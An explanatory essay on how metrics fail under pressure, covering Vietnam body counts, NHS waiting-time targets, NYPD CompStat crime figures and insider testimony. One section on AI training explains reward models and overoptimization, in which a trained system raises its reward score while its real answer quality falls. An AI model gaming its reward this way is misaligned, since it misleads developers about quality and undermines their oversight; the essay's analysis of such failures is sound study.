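# How organizations found out their metrics had failed and what made them stop using them

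## What it means for a metric to fail

A metric is a number that an organization uses to judge how well it is doing. It fails when it stops tracking what the organization cares about, and people often keep using it afterwards. In 2003 a committee of the British parliament described one such failure at a major hospital in England. The National Health Service, the country's tax-funded health system, had limited how long new eye patients could wait for a first appointment. The hospital met the limit by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, think the true number was probably higher.

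The metric here was the waiting time for a first appointment. The limit was a target, meaning a level of a metric that brings rewards if people reach it or punishment if they miss it. The health service ultimately wanted patients to keep their sight. That outcome is hard to measure across a whole country, so it used waiting times as a proxy, meaning something people measure in place of the goal. The hospital may have recorded every new patient's wait correctly.

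Researchers have studied three metrics of this kind in detail: the US Army's counts of enemy dead in Vietnam, NHS waiting times, and the crime figures that New York's police commanders answer for under a system called CompStat. AI developers face a similar difficulty with reward models, the learned scores they use to train their systems.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In 1976 the American methodologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Social scientists call this Campbell's law. John Eterno and Eli Silverman invoke it near the start of *The Crime Numbers Game*, their book about CompStat, according to a review of the same title (Allinson, 2012). The law predicts both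 that the number will become less accurate and that the work it measures will get worse. At the eye clinic, the work got worse whether or not anyone misreported a wait.

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation looked for something they could influence more easily. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate, or measure of the total money in the economy, that had kept the most stable relationship with national income, and set targets for it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for whichever aggregate a country had targeted. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

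The usual reference for the remark is Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a study of Britain's troubles after a change of monetary policy in 1971. He evidently also wrote the first-person account *Goodhart’s law* (2018), which describes the line as half a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The wording most people quote came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is blunter than either original, since Campbell described a matter of degree and Goodhart a tendency. Neither said how much or how quickly a given metric would deteriorate, which can only be settled by evidence from the particular case.

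Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding ring sales, which in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation will collapse. The correlation was real, but it depended on habits that held only while nobody was using ring sales to control births. In a related argument about forecasting, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people adjust their behavior when policy changes, so a relationship measured under the old policy is a poor guide to the new one.

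### Four ways to fail

A minister who knows only that a hospital has met its target cannot tell whether all is well. Bevan and Hood list three other possibilities, and a fourth comes from monetary policy.

People can falsify the reports by inventing events or deliberately misclassifying real ones. South Vietnamese commanders listed more men on their rosters than served and pocketed the extra pay. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces there, thought these "ghosts" might make up 10 percent of nominal strength, while the American adviser John Paul Vann estimated 20 percent. According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, no one could really know the true figure.

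Gaming a metric means improving the number in ways that do not serve the goal, and much of it breaks no rule. Moïse writes that in 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began judging coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved to waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to find the enemy. During the 2005 British election campaign, a voter confronted Prime Minister Tony Blair about the government's target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Because of the target, patients in many areas could not book appointments any further ahead.

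People can also put less effort into whatever nobody measures, as happened at the eye clinic. Bevan and Hood draw on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed why this is hard to prevent by designing better metrics. When important parts of a job go unmeasured, rewards will distort the work whether managers rely on a few good measures or a larger number of poor ones.

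A number can also be accurate but no longer bear on the goal. Monetary targets, for example, could stop being useful even if the money supply was counted correctly. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

These failures overlap, and writers classify them differently. Bevan and Hood, for instance, count the neglect of unmeasured work as gaming. The distinctions matter because no single check will find all four. An audit that compares a sample of original records with the reported figures catches a clerk who alters a total. It misses ghost soldiers, because they are in the original records, and it finds nothing wrong with the patrol boats' figures, because the searches took place.

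### How body counts worked

In Europe in 1944, Allied commanders could follow their progress on a map. Daddis (2009) explains in *No Sure Victory* that when American combat troops arrived in South Vietnam in 1965, there was no front line, and occupying terrain no longer indicated success. Washington also never permitted a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. The military therefore placed much of its hope in attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, until it gave up. In February 1966, the secretaries of defense and state, Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, gave Westmoreland goals for the year that included inflicting enemy losses at a rate "as high as their capability to put men into the field".

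Officers called the moment when enemy losses overtook replacements the crossover point. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) describes it as the point at which the Americans could kill, capture or deter more soldiers than North Vietnam could or would recruit, train and send south. Finding that point required an estimate of enemy losses, and McNamara later gave this as the reason for counting bodies.

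The units that did the fighting also did much of the counting of enemy dead. In 1966 Westmoreland's headquarters, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), defined a confirmed kill as a body that had been counted and was that of a male of fighting age or of anyone known to have carried arms. Patrols counted bodies on the ground, and observers in aircraft were supposed to apply the same criteria. Units were not to report probable kills. Headquarters then added an allowance for the wounded to its figure for enemy losses. For every 100 known dead, it assumed that another 28 would later die of their wounds or be permanently disabled, and by 1967 it had raised this to 35.

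The body count gained much of its standing from the battle of the Ia Drang valley in November 1965. One battalion, under Lieutenant Colonel Harold Moore, reported that it had counted 634 enemy dead and estimated another 1,215, while 75 of its own men were killed. Westmoreland called the battle an "unprecedented victory". MACV did not publicize the losses of a second battalion, which lost 151 men in an ambush nearby. Daddis argues that the battle gave officers a measure familiar from earlier wars, and that other officers then compared themselves with Moore.

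Superiors also judged officers by their units' body counts. Officers who failed to report high counts hurt their chances of promotion, according to Moïse. They had little time to distinguish themselves in other ways, since a field command generally lasted six or twelve months and winning over a district took longer. When McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he complained that its count was lower than another unit's. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest among its platoons that awarded 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for a captured crew-served weapon and 200 for a tactical radio, and deducted 500 for each American killed.

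MACV collected more than 180 metrics, and Askonas argues that Westmoreland did not rely too heavily on this one. The pressure fell on officers in the field, who reported the number and were held accountable for it.

### The two NHS targets

From 2001 the Department of Health published annual star ratings for NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services in England. Each trust received a single score based on about 50 kinds of target, and a small group of "key targets" mattered most. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal, while trusts that did well could earn more freedom from inspection. The trusts supplied much of the data.

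The four-hour target applies to accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The clock stops when the hospital admits the patient to a bed, transfers them elsewhere or sends them home. Each year under the star ratings, trusts had to raise the share of patients who left A&E within four hours. The Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* records that the operational standard set in 2010 is at least 95 percent. That figure remains the constitutional standard, but the National Audit Office notes that NHS England has set lower interim targets since 2023. The target for March 2026 was 78 percent, according to the King's Fund, and the planning objective for the following three years is 82 percent. A patient who leaves after three hours and 59 minutes counts as a success, one who leaves two minutes later counts as a failure, and a ten-hour wait counts the same as a five-hour wait.

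The 18-week target covers planned hospital care, such as a hip replacement, and runs from referral to the start of treatment. The full standard is that 92 percent of waits should be within 18 weeks. The target developed from the much looser limits in the star ratings, which set a maximum wait for admission of 12 months by March 2003 and nine months by March 2004. The Health Foundation's *Progress* (2026) reports that the NHS met an interim target of 65 percent in March 2026 and aims to meet the full standard again by 2029.

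### CompStat

The New York Police Department launched CompStat, originally short for "compare stats", in 1994. Allinson describes it as a central planning and research unit that sets numerical targets for reducing crime across the department and in its subunits. The headline figure covers seven major crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. The unit's managers review the latest numbers at regular strategy meetings and assign credit or blame. These meetings are weekly in many accounts and "bi-weekly" in Allinson's. Precinct commanders, who run the local police districts, have to explain any rise in the numbers in front of their superiors. An official of the patrol officers' union called the meetings "famously stressful".

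How the police classify an incident determines whether it enters the headline figure. An officer takes the victim's complaint and writes a report, which supervisors can revise. A break-in counts toward the figure if it is recorded as a burglary, but not if it is recorded as criminal trespass, which is a misdemeanor. The value of stolen goods separates grand larceny from a lesser theft. A precinct therefore produces the figures that the department uses to judge its commander, much as a battalion did in Vietnam. By 2012, at least a third of the 515 largest American police departments had adopted similar programs.

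### Reward models

Some of an AI system's work is easy to check, such as a program that can be tested or a sum with a right answer. Most other requests, such as those for advice or an essay, have no such check, and asking people to grade every answer during training would take too long and cost too much. A reward model, which is trained on judgments of quality, scores the answers instead. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which developers have applied to language models since around 2022.

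Developers first have a language model write two answers to the same request, and human labelers mark the one they prefer. After collecting many such pairs, the developers train a second model that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, R. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If both answers score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the gaps, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged, and a score has no meaning as an absolute grade.

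The reward model then takes the labelers' place in reinforcement learning. The language model answers a batch of new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers can also skip this training and have the language model write several answers, then keep the one with the highest score.

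When a system is trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that labelers prefer, the goal is good answers, the labelers' preferences are the proxy, and the score built on them is the metric. A hospital can ease off once it reaches its target of 95 percent, but reinforcement learning has no such target and keeps pushing the score up. Unlike a battalion, which reported its own body count, the system does not report its own score, but it can still raise the score without improving its answers. Developers call it overoptimization when the score rises while the real quality of the answers falls.

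### Two senses of drift

Reward-model drift is a widening gap between what a reward model scores highly and what its makers want. The term covers two processes with different causes.

A metric can fail because the system being trained on it changes. For a reward model, labelers compared answers from an early version of the language model, and reinforcement learning then changes how that model writes. After enough training, its answers may look nothing like the ones the labelers compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. This can happen within a single training run, even when the users and what they want don't change.

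In the other, the system may stay the same while people bring new kinds of request or come to want something different from the same request. The reward model keeps scoring by the old judgments, but an answer that labelers rightly preferred two years ago may now be out of date. This resembles the monetary targets after 1975, in that the scores still match the original judgments but those judgments are no longer relevant to the goal.

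Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially those that give only a score, with no written critique, become less reliable when the subject or difficulty of the questions shifts, which may happen when users change. They also become less reliable when the format of the reasoning shifts, which may happen when training changes the system. If only the system has changed, new comparisons of its answers, judged by the old standard, may be enough, but if people's needs have changed, the developers have to revise the standard itself.

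### Noticing, accepting and acting

Someone may notice that a metric has failed long before the organization stops using it. The people with authority over the metric usually have to accept that it misleads them before they drop it, repair it or decide to keep it despite its faults. Organizations also abandon metrics for unrelated reasons, such as a change of government, so abandoning a metric does not prove that anyone accepted its failure.

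MACV's estimates of enemy strength, which were separate from the body count, show that an organization can notice that a metric is wrong and change it without its leaders accepting the correction. By early 1967, Moïse writes, MACV's intelligence staff knew that they were seriously underestimating guerrillas, militia and political cadres. By May their chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, had new figures ready. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked them. At conferences that summer, even the lowest figures that MACV's analysts could defend pointed to a total well over 400,000, while the official total was 297,000. Headquarters changed its estimate in October, but its commanders still did not accept the higher total. Headquarters raised the figure for guerrillas but removed the militias and political cadres from the count, so the total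 fell to 235,852.

People in charge often have reasons not to look for gaming. *Goodhart's law* points out that authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may not step in when they see others manipulating the outcome. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit behind the NHS star ratings and thought a suspicious reader might think its absence was deliberate. In the Soviet Union, the bodies that supervised factories shared the factories' interest in the output figures, and they knowingly tolerated gaming or even encouraged it.

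## What people inside the organizations reported

The people who fill in the reports are usually the first to know that a metric has gone wrong. Some have later described what happened in surveys and testimony, and a few have secretly recorded their superiors. Their accounts can show how a false number came about and who wanted it, but they cover only what those people saw or heard, which was rarely the whole organization.

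### Army officers on the body count

H. Norman Schwarzkopf commanded a battalion in Vietnam before leading American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq. Moïse quotes him as saying that after a battle, someone would often ask him over the radio for the body count. Schwarzkopf would say he didn't know, and the caller would tell him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 so the caller would stop asking. He said that he and his fellow officers "all knew that we had lied about body count".

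The Army heard similar things from its own officers during the war. In 1970 Lieutenant General Ray Peers completed an investigation of the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers had killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. He wrote privately to Westmoreland, by now the Army's chief of staff, and described an army that had lost its ethical compass. Small Wars Journal's *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army* credits this letter with prompting a study of the officer corps. Westmoreland ordered the study in April, and the US Army War College finished it, as the *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), by the end of June.

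The college collected questionnaires from 415 officers, mostly students and teachers at Army schools, and about 250 of them also joined group discussions. They talked about ethics and competence in general, not just about Vietnam. The college concluded that inaccurate reporting was "rampant throughout the Army", and officers of every rank in the sample, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, had noticed it. It listed the body count, aircraft readiness and the rate of soldiers absent without leave among the areas where reported accomplishments differed from real ones.

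Officers repeatedly described a commander who held his post briefly, was "engulfed in producing statistical results" and was determined to send optimistic reports to his superiors. One captain said officers were reluctant to report the true condition of their equipment because they and their superiors held their positions so briefly that even one poor report would reflect harshly on them.

The college acknowledged that its sample was in some respects an elite and could not represent the whole officer corps. It also acknowledged that it had gathered perceptions, and that complaints about superiors can be excuses for a person's own failings. But the answers varied little by rank, branch or education. Researchers at West Point, the Army's academy, heard much the same in separate interviews with ten young officers who were resigning, who believed the system forced commanders to lie and cheat,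 if necessary, to stay competitive. False reporting was common knowledge among these officers by 1970, but nobody had asked them how inaccurate any particular count was.

In 1974, Douglas Kinnard asked Army generals directly about the body count. Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, had been chief of operations analysis at Westmoreland's headquarters in 1966 and 1967. Jones (2026), in an essay on Kinnard's book *The War Managers*, writes that Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promised them anonymity, and got a 64 percent response rate. The bookseller World of Books gives the rate as 67 percent in its description of the book and adds that Kinnard interviewed 20 of the generals afterwards.

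Of those who replied, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated". At either response rate, that is about 70 generals, or some 40 percent of everyone Kinnard asked. Of those who replied, 55 percent also called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with American ones, a "misleading device to estimate progress". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces some of the generals' comments. One wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another called the scale of the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army".

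These answers carry weight because the generals had held the commands that received the counts and were criticizing a system they had helped to run. Hindsight may have made them harsher. By 1974 a quarter of them thought the United States should never have gone beyond advising the South Vietnamese, and another 28 percent said the war had not been worth the effort. Only 14 percent said the results were worth it, while 25 percent said they were worth it but the effort should have been greater, and 8 percent did not answer. But more generals criticized the body count than rejected the war. We can't tell from their answer how large the error was, since "often inflated" could describe counts a tenth too high or three times too high.

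### Whether total enemy losses were too high

Moïse thinks the United States did not necessarily overstate how many enemy soldiers it had killed. In his judgment, the deaths nobody could count at least balanced the ones that officers invented. He argues that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died were killed or died where American or South Vietnamese troops had a chance to count them. Artillery and aircraft bombarded places that nobody inspected afterwards, disease killed many others, and communist units often carried off their dead. MACV's extra allowance for every 100 known dead covered only the wounded.

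This argument is based on how the two sides fought, and no one can check it against a full count because North Vietnam and its allies in the South published few detailed statistics during or after the war. But it does show why the generals' answers cannot establish the total number of deaths. Even an officer who knows whether he made up a number doesn't know how many people died in a forest that his side shelled from miles away.

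Even if the total was about right, the count was a poor way to compare officers. Suppose one battalion commander counts 100 bodies and another invents 100. The second report might make up for uncounted deaths elsewhere, but it wouldn't show how well that commander fought. The invented and uncounted deaths also might not stay in balance. If the Army relied more on bombing one month and on infantry patrols the next, the reported total could rise while actual deaths fell.

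### New York's retired police

In September 2008 John Eterno, himself a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman mailed an anonymous questionnaire to 1,200 retired officers who had held the rank of captain or higher. They received 491 replies (41 percent). According to The New York Times' *Retired Officers Raise Questions on Crime Data*, 323 of these were from people who had retired after 1995, CompStat's first full year.

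The questionnaire asked retired officers whether they were "aware" of changes to crime reports and, if so, how ethical the changes were. Press accounts gave different totals, which the detailed figures in City Journal, a magazine that defended CompStat, help to reconcile. Of the 309 people who answered the first question, 157 said they were aware of changes. The New York Times gave that total as 160, which is the number who answered the question about ethics. About 36 of the 160 called the changes ethical, 86 called them highly unethical, and the other 38 evidently chose something in between. The Times combined the last two groups, 124 people, when it reported that "more than a hundred" retired officers had described manipulation. Eterno's figure of "over 80", which ABC7 New York broadcast, fits the 86 who chose the harshest answer.

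The 36 who saw nothing wrong are a reminder that the police often have good reason to reclassify a crime, as when a witness changes their story. Other changes are harder to defend. Retired officers told the researchers in interviews that some commanders searched eBay and catalogs for lower prices for stolen goods, because a theft of $1,000 or less didn't count as grand larceny and was left out of the headline figure. The officers also said that commanders or their aides went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file a complaint.

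The department objected that knowing of a changed report is weak evidence of how common such changes were. Its chief spokesman, Paul Browne, told The New York Times that the retirees might all have been thinking of the same notorious case. He added that only 37 of the 323 had been precinct commanders and that anonymous retirees might have personal motives for their answers. City Journal compared the survey to asking retired editors of The New York Times whether they knew of a reporter inventing quotations. All of them would say yes, because they would remember Jayson Blair, who did so and resigned in 2003.

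Eterno called the idea that everyone had the same incident in mind "ludicrous", but the survey had not asked about firsthand knowledge or the number of incidents. He and Silverman therefore changed the questions for a larger survey in March 2012 (Eterno and Silverman, 2012, *Recent editorial Policing by the Numbers in The New York Times*). They emailed 4,069 retirees of all ranks and received 1,962 replies (48.2 percent). *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) analyzed 1,770 of these, excluding people who retired before 1981 or gave no usable retirement date.

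The main question was whether retirees, based on their experience, had "personal knowledge of any instances in which crime reports were changed" so that the numbers would "look better than they were". Those who said yes also indicated how many times. Retirees also rated, from 1 to 10, how much pressure precinct staff had felt from their superiors.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
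|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the main question | 469 | 403 | 860 |
| Knew of at least one changed report | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more | 15.4% | 13.4% | 28.5% |
| Average pressure to downgrade major crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Average pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Almost a third of the officers who retired before CompStat knew of changed reports, so the practice predated CompStat. The share was not much higher among those who retired in CompStat's first years, but it was much higher among those who retired after 2001. Eterno and colleagues suggest that further reductions became harder once reported crime had fallen by more than 60 percent. Memory may explain part of the difference, since someone who retired in 1985 had to think back 27 years.

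The new wording only partly addressed the critics' objection. Eterno and colleagues acknowledge that "personal knowledge" could still come from someone else. They think it very unlikely that many retirees meant the same incident, because the respondents had served in different decades and in many of the department's 76 precincts and other commands. The respondents' written comments also showed no sign of repeated stories.

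Even so, the survey counted officers who knew of changed reports, not the changed reports themselves. If no two retirees had the same incident in mind, their answers add up to at least 2,860 incidents over more than three decades. For comparison, the department's auditors checked 47,510 crime reports in 2009 alone. The true number of incidents could be far higher, because "five or more" has no upper limit and most officers did not take part, or lower, if some retirees had the same incident in mind.

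The survey offers better evidence about the reasons for the changes. For each extra point of pressure to downgrade crimes that retirees reported, the odds that they knew of a changed report were 36% higher, after allowing for retirement year, rank and other differences. The same people answered both questions, so a resentful retiree might have exaggerated both answers. But the researchers found these retirees through a database of people willing to help the department in emergencies, who probably viewed it more favorably than most retirees did.

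### The Schoolcraft recordings

Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded the roll calls at which supervisors gave officers their instructions, and the Village Voice published the recordings in 2010. *Our Most Recent Comments* (Eterno and Silverman, 2010) reports that supervisors can clearly be heard telling officers not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come to the station house. Department rules required officers to take such reports. Supervisors gave these instructions to entire shifts, so the practice was not limited to one officer.

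Recordings avoid two weaknesses of the surveys because they don't depend on memory and listeners can judge the words for themselves. They can also capture officers turning victims away, which an audit of crime reports would miss. An auditor can compare a complaint form with the crime category entered later, but a victim who was turned away has no form to check. The tapes don't show how many victims the precinct turned away or whether other precincts did the same. Officers elsewhere, including Adyl Polanco and Sergeant Robert Borrelli, also produced evidence of manipulation, but a few determined whistleblowers are not a representative sample of the city's police.

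On October 31, 2009, before the recordings became public, police officers entered Schoolcraft's apartment and took him to a hospital against his will, where he spent six days in the psychiatric ward. He sued the city the following year. The department's investigators confirmed his allegations about crime reports, but the department kept their findings secret until a reporter revealed them in March 2012. Eterno and colleagues write that the department also punished Polanco and other whistleblowers.

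In March 2010, the month after the press reported the survey of retired captains, Roy Richter, the president of the captains' union, warned members that the department would make an example of anyone it caught deliberately misclassifying a crime. He pointed to the media interest in CompStat and wrote that "suffering through a 'bad Compstat' is a much more desirable fate".

### Washington's commanders before Congress

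Police commanders in Washington, D.C., gave their accounts while most of them still held their posts. In August 2025 President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency in the city and sent in the National Guard, although police figures showed crime falling. Republicans on a House of Representatives committee then investigated whether the police had manipulated those figures. In October and November the committee interviewed the commanders of the city's seven police districts and an eighth commander whom the department had suspended. The two parties' staffs published opposing reports on the interviews, five days apart, and identified the commanders only by letter.

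The House Oversight Committee's Republican report, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), accuses Chief Pamela Smith of pressing commanders to keep crimes out of a public daily report that covers nine kinds of felony. The chief or her deputies questioned commanders about crime five times a week, twice in person and three times by video. Commander A described a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander had reported it as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the daily report, but a senior official insisted on "endangerment with a firearm", which does not. Commander B had found apparent burglaries recorded as unlawful entry and theft. Several commanders said they could lose their jobs for bringing the chief bad news. Smith announced her resignation six days before the report came out.

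The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) presents the same witnesses as defenders of the data. It says all eight reported that crime had fallen considerably since 2023. Commander D reported experiencing no pressure to reclassify crimes, and Commander F said there had not been even indirect pressure to use the new lesser categories more often. Commander D also thought that most incidents now recorded as endangerment would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge of a weapon, which is even less serious. Commander B said there was a reason to be honest, because hiding crimes would lead the chief to send officers and equipment elsewhere.

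The commanders' quotations conflict less than the two reports do. Commander A described improper pressure to reclassify shootings but also said, "crime is down from 2023, I will say that. I've lived that." Commander D agreed that people feared a transfer if their numbers rose, but reported feeling no pressure to alter a classification. Commanders can face intense pressure over a number without being ordered to falsify it, and some crimes can be left out of the figures while crime as a whole is falling.

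Both staffs claimed more than their quotations support. The Republican report attributes statements about improper reclassification to "the commanders," but its detailed examples come from only two of them. The Democratic report says that the commanders "consistently" denied such pressure, but Commander A did not deny it. The Republicans had not released the full transcripts when the Democratic report appeared, so readers could not tell what either side had left out. Prosecutors had also checked some of the crime records themselves, and a leaked draft of their findings gives some evidence of how often such misclassification happened.

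### Why insiders speak late

Knowledge of false reporting tends to stay near the bottom of an organization. The Army War College found that officers noticed fewer departures from the Army's standards the more senior they were. Many officers, some as senior as lieutenant colonel, said the College's group discussions were the first time their superiors had asked for their opinions.

People who speak up also risk their careers, and retirement removes only part of the danger. After *The War Managers* came out in 1977, Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times to find out which general had made a particular comment, but Kinnard would not tell him. In 1983 a court subpoenaed the questionnaires for the broadcaster CBS, which Westmoreland was suing for libel, and Kinnard hired lawyers to resist. To speak up, many insiders would also have to admit their own part in what happened. Schwarzkopf did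 so after he became famous. Nobody in the 2008 police survey confessed to changing a report, though the questionnaire had not asked them to.

Organizations can also delay the release of what their members report. The Army restricted the 1970 study to official use until June 1973, after its combat units had left Vietnam. Unions can speak earlier because they don't have to identify the members who told them. In March 2004, four years before the first survey of retired captains, two New York police unions declared that downgrading was "a truth that is widely known by members of the department". Even if most officers knew of the practice, we couldn't tell from that how many reports it affected.

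Anonymous accounts are hard to check because an investigator cannot trace an unnamed retiree's story back to a particular report. Insiders may also be no better than outsiders at judging the overall effect. The retirees in the 2012 survey could describe what happened to reports in their own precincts, but they had to guess how much crime had fallen citywide. About 60 percent of them lacked confidence in New York's official claim that major crime had fallen by roughly 80 percent since 1990. Most of these doubters still believed that crime had fallen, and on average they put the drop at 42 percent.

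## Signs of failure in the figures themselves

People outside an organization often have only its published figures, but those can be enough to reveal a problem. Cases may cluster just inside a target, totals may not add up, or two numbers that should move together may diverge.

### Clusters just inside a target

A threshold effect is an unnatural cluster of cases just on the right side of a target. England's four-hour target for A&E produced one. Without a deadline, roughly as many patients would leave in the ten minutes after the four-hour mark as in the ten minutes before it, but far more left before it. In records from 2004, Thomas Locker and Suzanne Mason found that 12.3 percent of patients admitted to a bed left A&E in the last 20 minutes before the deadline, as did 3.6 percent of those sent home. The cluster was still there in 2011–13, when more than 10 percent of all patients at major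 departments left in the final ten minutes, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

Ambulance trusts' response times clustered more sharply, at eight minutes. Trusts had to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies ("category A" calls) within that time, and from 2002–03 this was a key target in the star ratings. Bevan and Hood compare two patterns. In one, the number of responses declines unevenly from minute to minute, as expected. In the other, it jumps at eight minutes and then drops, which strongly implies that staff had recorded responses of between eight and nine minutes as taking less than eight. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes.

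A cluster alone can't show whether staff changed the recorded time or hurried the patient along, since either would move cases across the line. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, looked for signs of altered times at four hours. If staff record true waits in minutes, each last digit should appear about equally often. The digits deviated only slightly from this pattern, which suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1 percent of records. The test would miss a clerk who took exactly ten minutes off every late departure, but other evidence also points to real changes in waits. In 2011–12, 23 percent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and risked fines. Hospitals willing to falsify times would presumably have falsified a few more to meet the target. Admissions also jumped just before four hours, which altered times alone would not explain.

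Hospital trusts clustered at the threshold of the NHS 18-week waiting target. *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes a study of all 144 non-specialist acute trusts in England between January 2016 and September 2021. Year after year, a large number of trusts had exactly the required 92 percent of patients within 18 weeks, and far fewer scored just above it. The researchers suggest that trusts close to the standard did the minimum needed to meet it, perhaps by choosing patients based on how long they had waited rather than how ill they were. They acknowledge that the study was not designed to investigate motives.

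The cluster disappeared in 2020–21 because most hospitals could not meet the standard during the pandemic, so its disappearance doesn't mean that trusts had started to choose patients differently. A threshold effect appears only when people can reach the target with some extra effort, so this test works poorly on organizations far below the target or comfortably above it.

Checking the figures also misses anything that happens before the clock starts. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The A&E figures would show nothing odd about those waits. Some ambulance trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, so ambulances reached more calls within eight minutes but rural patients waited longer. Trusts also had considerable freedom over which calls to count. The share of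 emergency calls they classed as category A ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, far more than differences in illness could plausibly explain.

### What the four-hour target did to patients

The spike at four hours shows that hospitals reacted to the target. To find out how that affected patients, Gruber and colleagues had to estimate how long people would have waited without the target. They could not compare waits before and after its introduction because no systematic records exist from before 2004. They also could not compare hospitals with and without the target because it applied to every public A&E department in England.

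The researchers used data on 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval after arrival and assumed that the target changed waits only within a window around four hours. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts outside the window and extended it across the window to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval without the target.

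The window began at three hours, where the counts started to change sharply. The researchers adjusted its end point until the surplus of patients leaving before four hours, compared with the curve, equaled the shortage after four hours. This is reasonable if the target affects when patients leave but not how many come. The method put the end of the window at six hours and 40 minutes. The target had cut waits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 percent, for patients who left within the window. It had cut them by an average of 59 minutes for patients it moved from after the four-hour mark to before it.

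Deaths are harder to compare, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Moving some of them to an earlier departure raises the death rate among people who leave just before four hours, even if the target has no effect on anyone's health. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that this change in the mix of patients would produce by itself:

expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left between three and four hours anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients moved from after four hours)

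Here ρ is the share of patients who would have left in that hour anyway. The researchers estimated the two rates from another smooth curve, fitted to the death rate at each length of stay. Suppose that ρ is 60 percent, and that 2 percent of the patients who would have left in that hour anyway and 4 percent of those who would have left later would die within 30 days. The expected rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.8 percent. If only 2.4 percent die, the target has apparently prevented four deaths for every 1,000 patients.

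The real result was close to this invented example. Mortality within 30 days was about 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a reduction of 14 percent. The reduction shrank to about 3 percent after a year, but so many people use A&E that IFS estimates there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The same target distorted doctors' decisions. It raised the chance of admission by about 12 percent. The extra patients received little further treatment in hospital, so departments seem to have admitted many of them just to meet the target. Payments to hospitals for these patients' care rose by about 5 percent. The deaths still fell, although many people would call such admissions gaming.

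Gruber and colleagues attribute the fall in mortality to faster care rather than extra admissions, based on two comparisons. Waiting times and mortality fell more for patients with more dangerous diagnoses, but their admissions did not rise more. When wards were full, departments made fewer extra admissions, but mortality fell by about as much as on other days. The largest benefits were in conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where delay is dangerous.

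The method assumes that the target did not slow care for patients who would have left within three hours. The researchers found that when many patients were nearing the deadline, doctors delayed new arrivals who were likely to stay three to four hours, but they found no such jump in waits for those likely to leave sooner. The method also assumes that the patients whose departures were moved to before four hours were typical of everyone who would have stayed longer. They were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance, but had a slightly worse record of earlier illness. If anything, this difference would make the target look less beneficial than it was.

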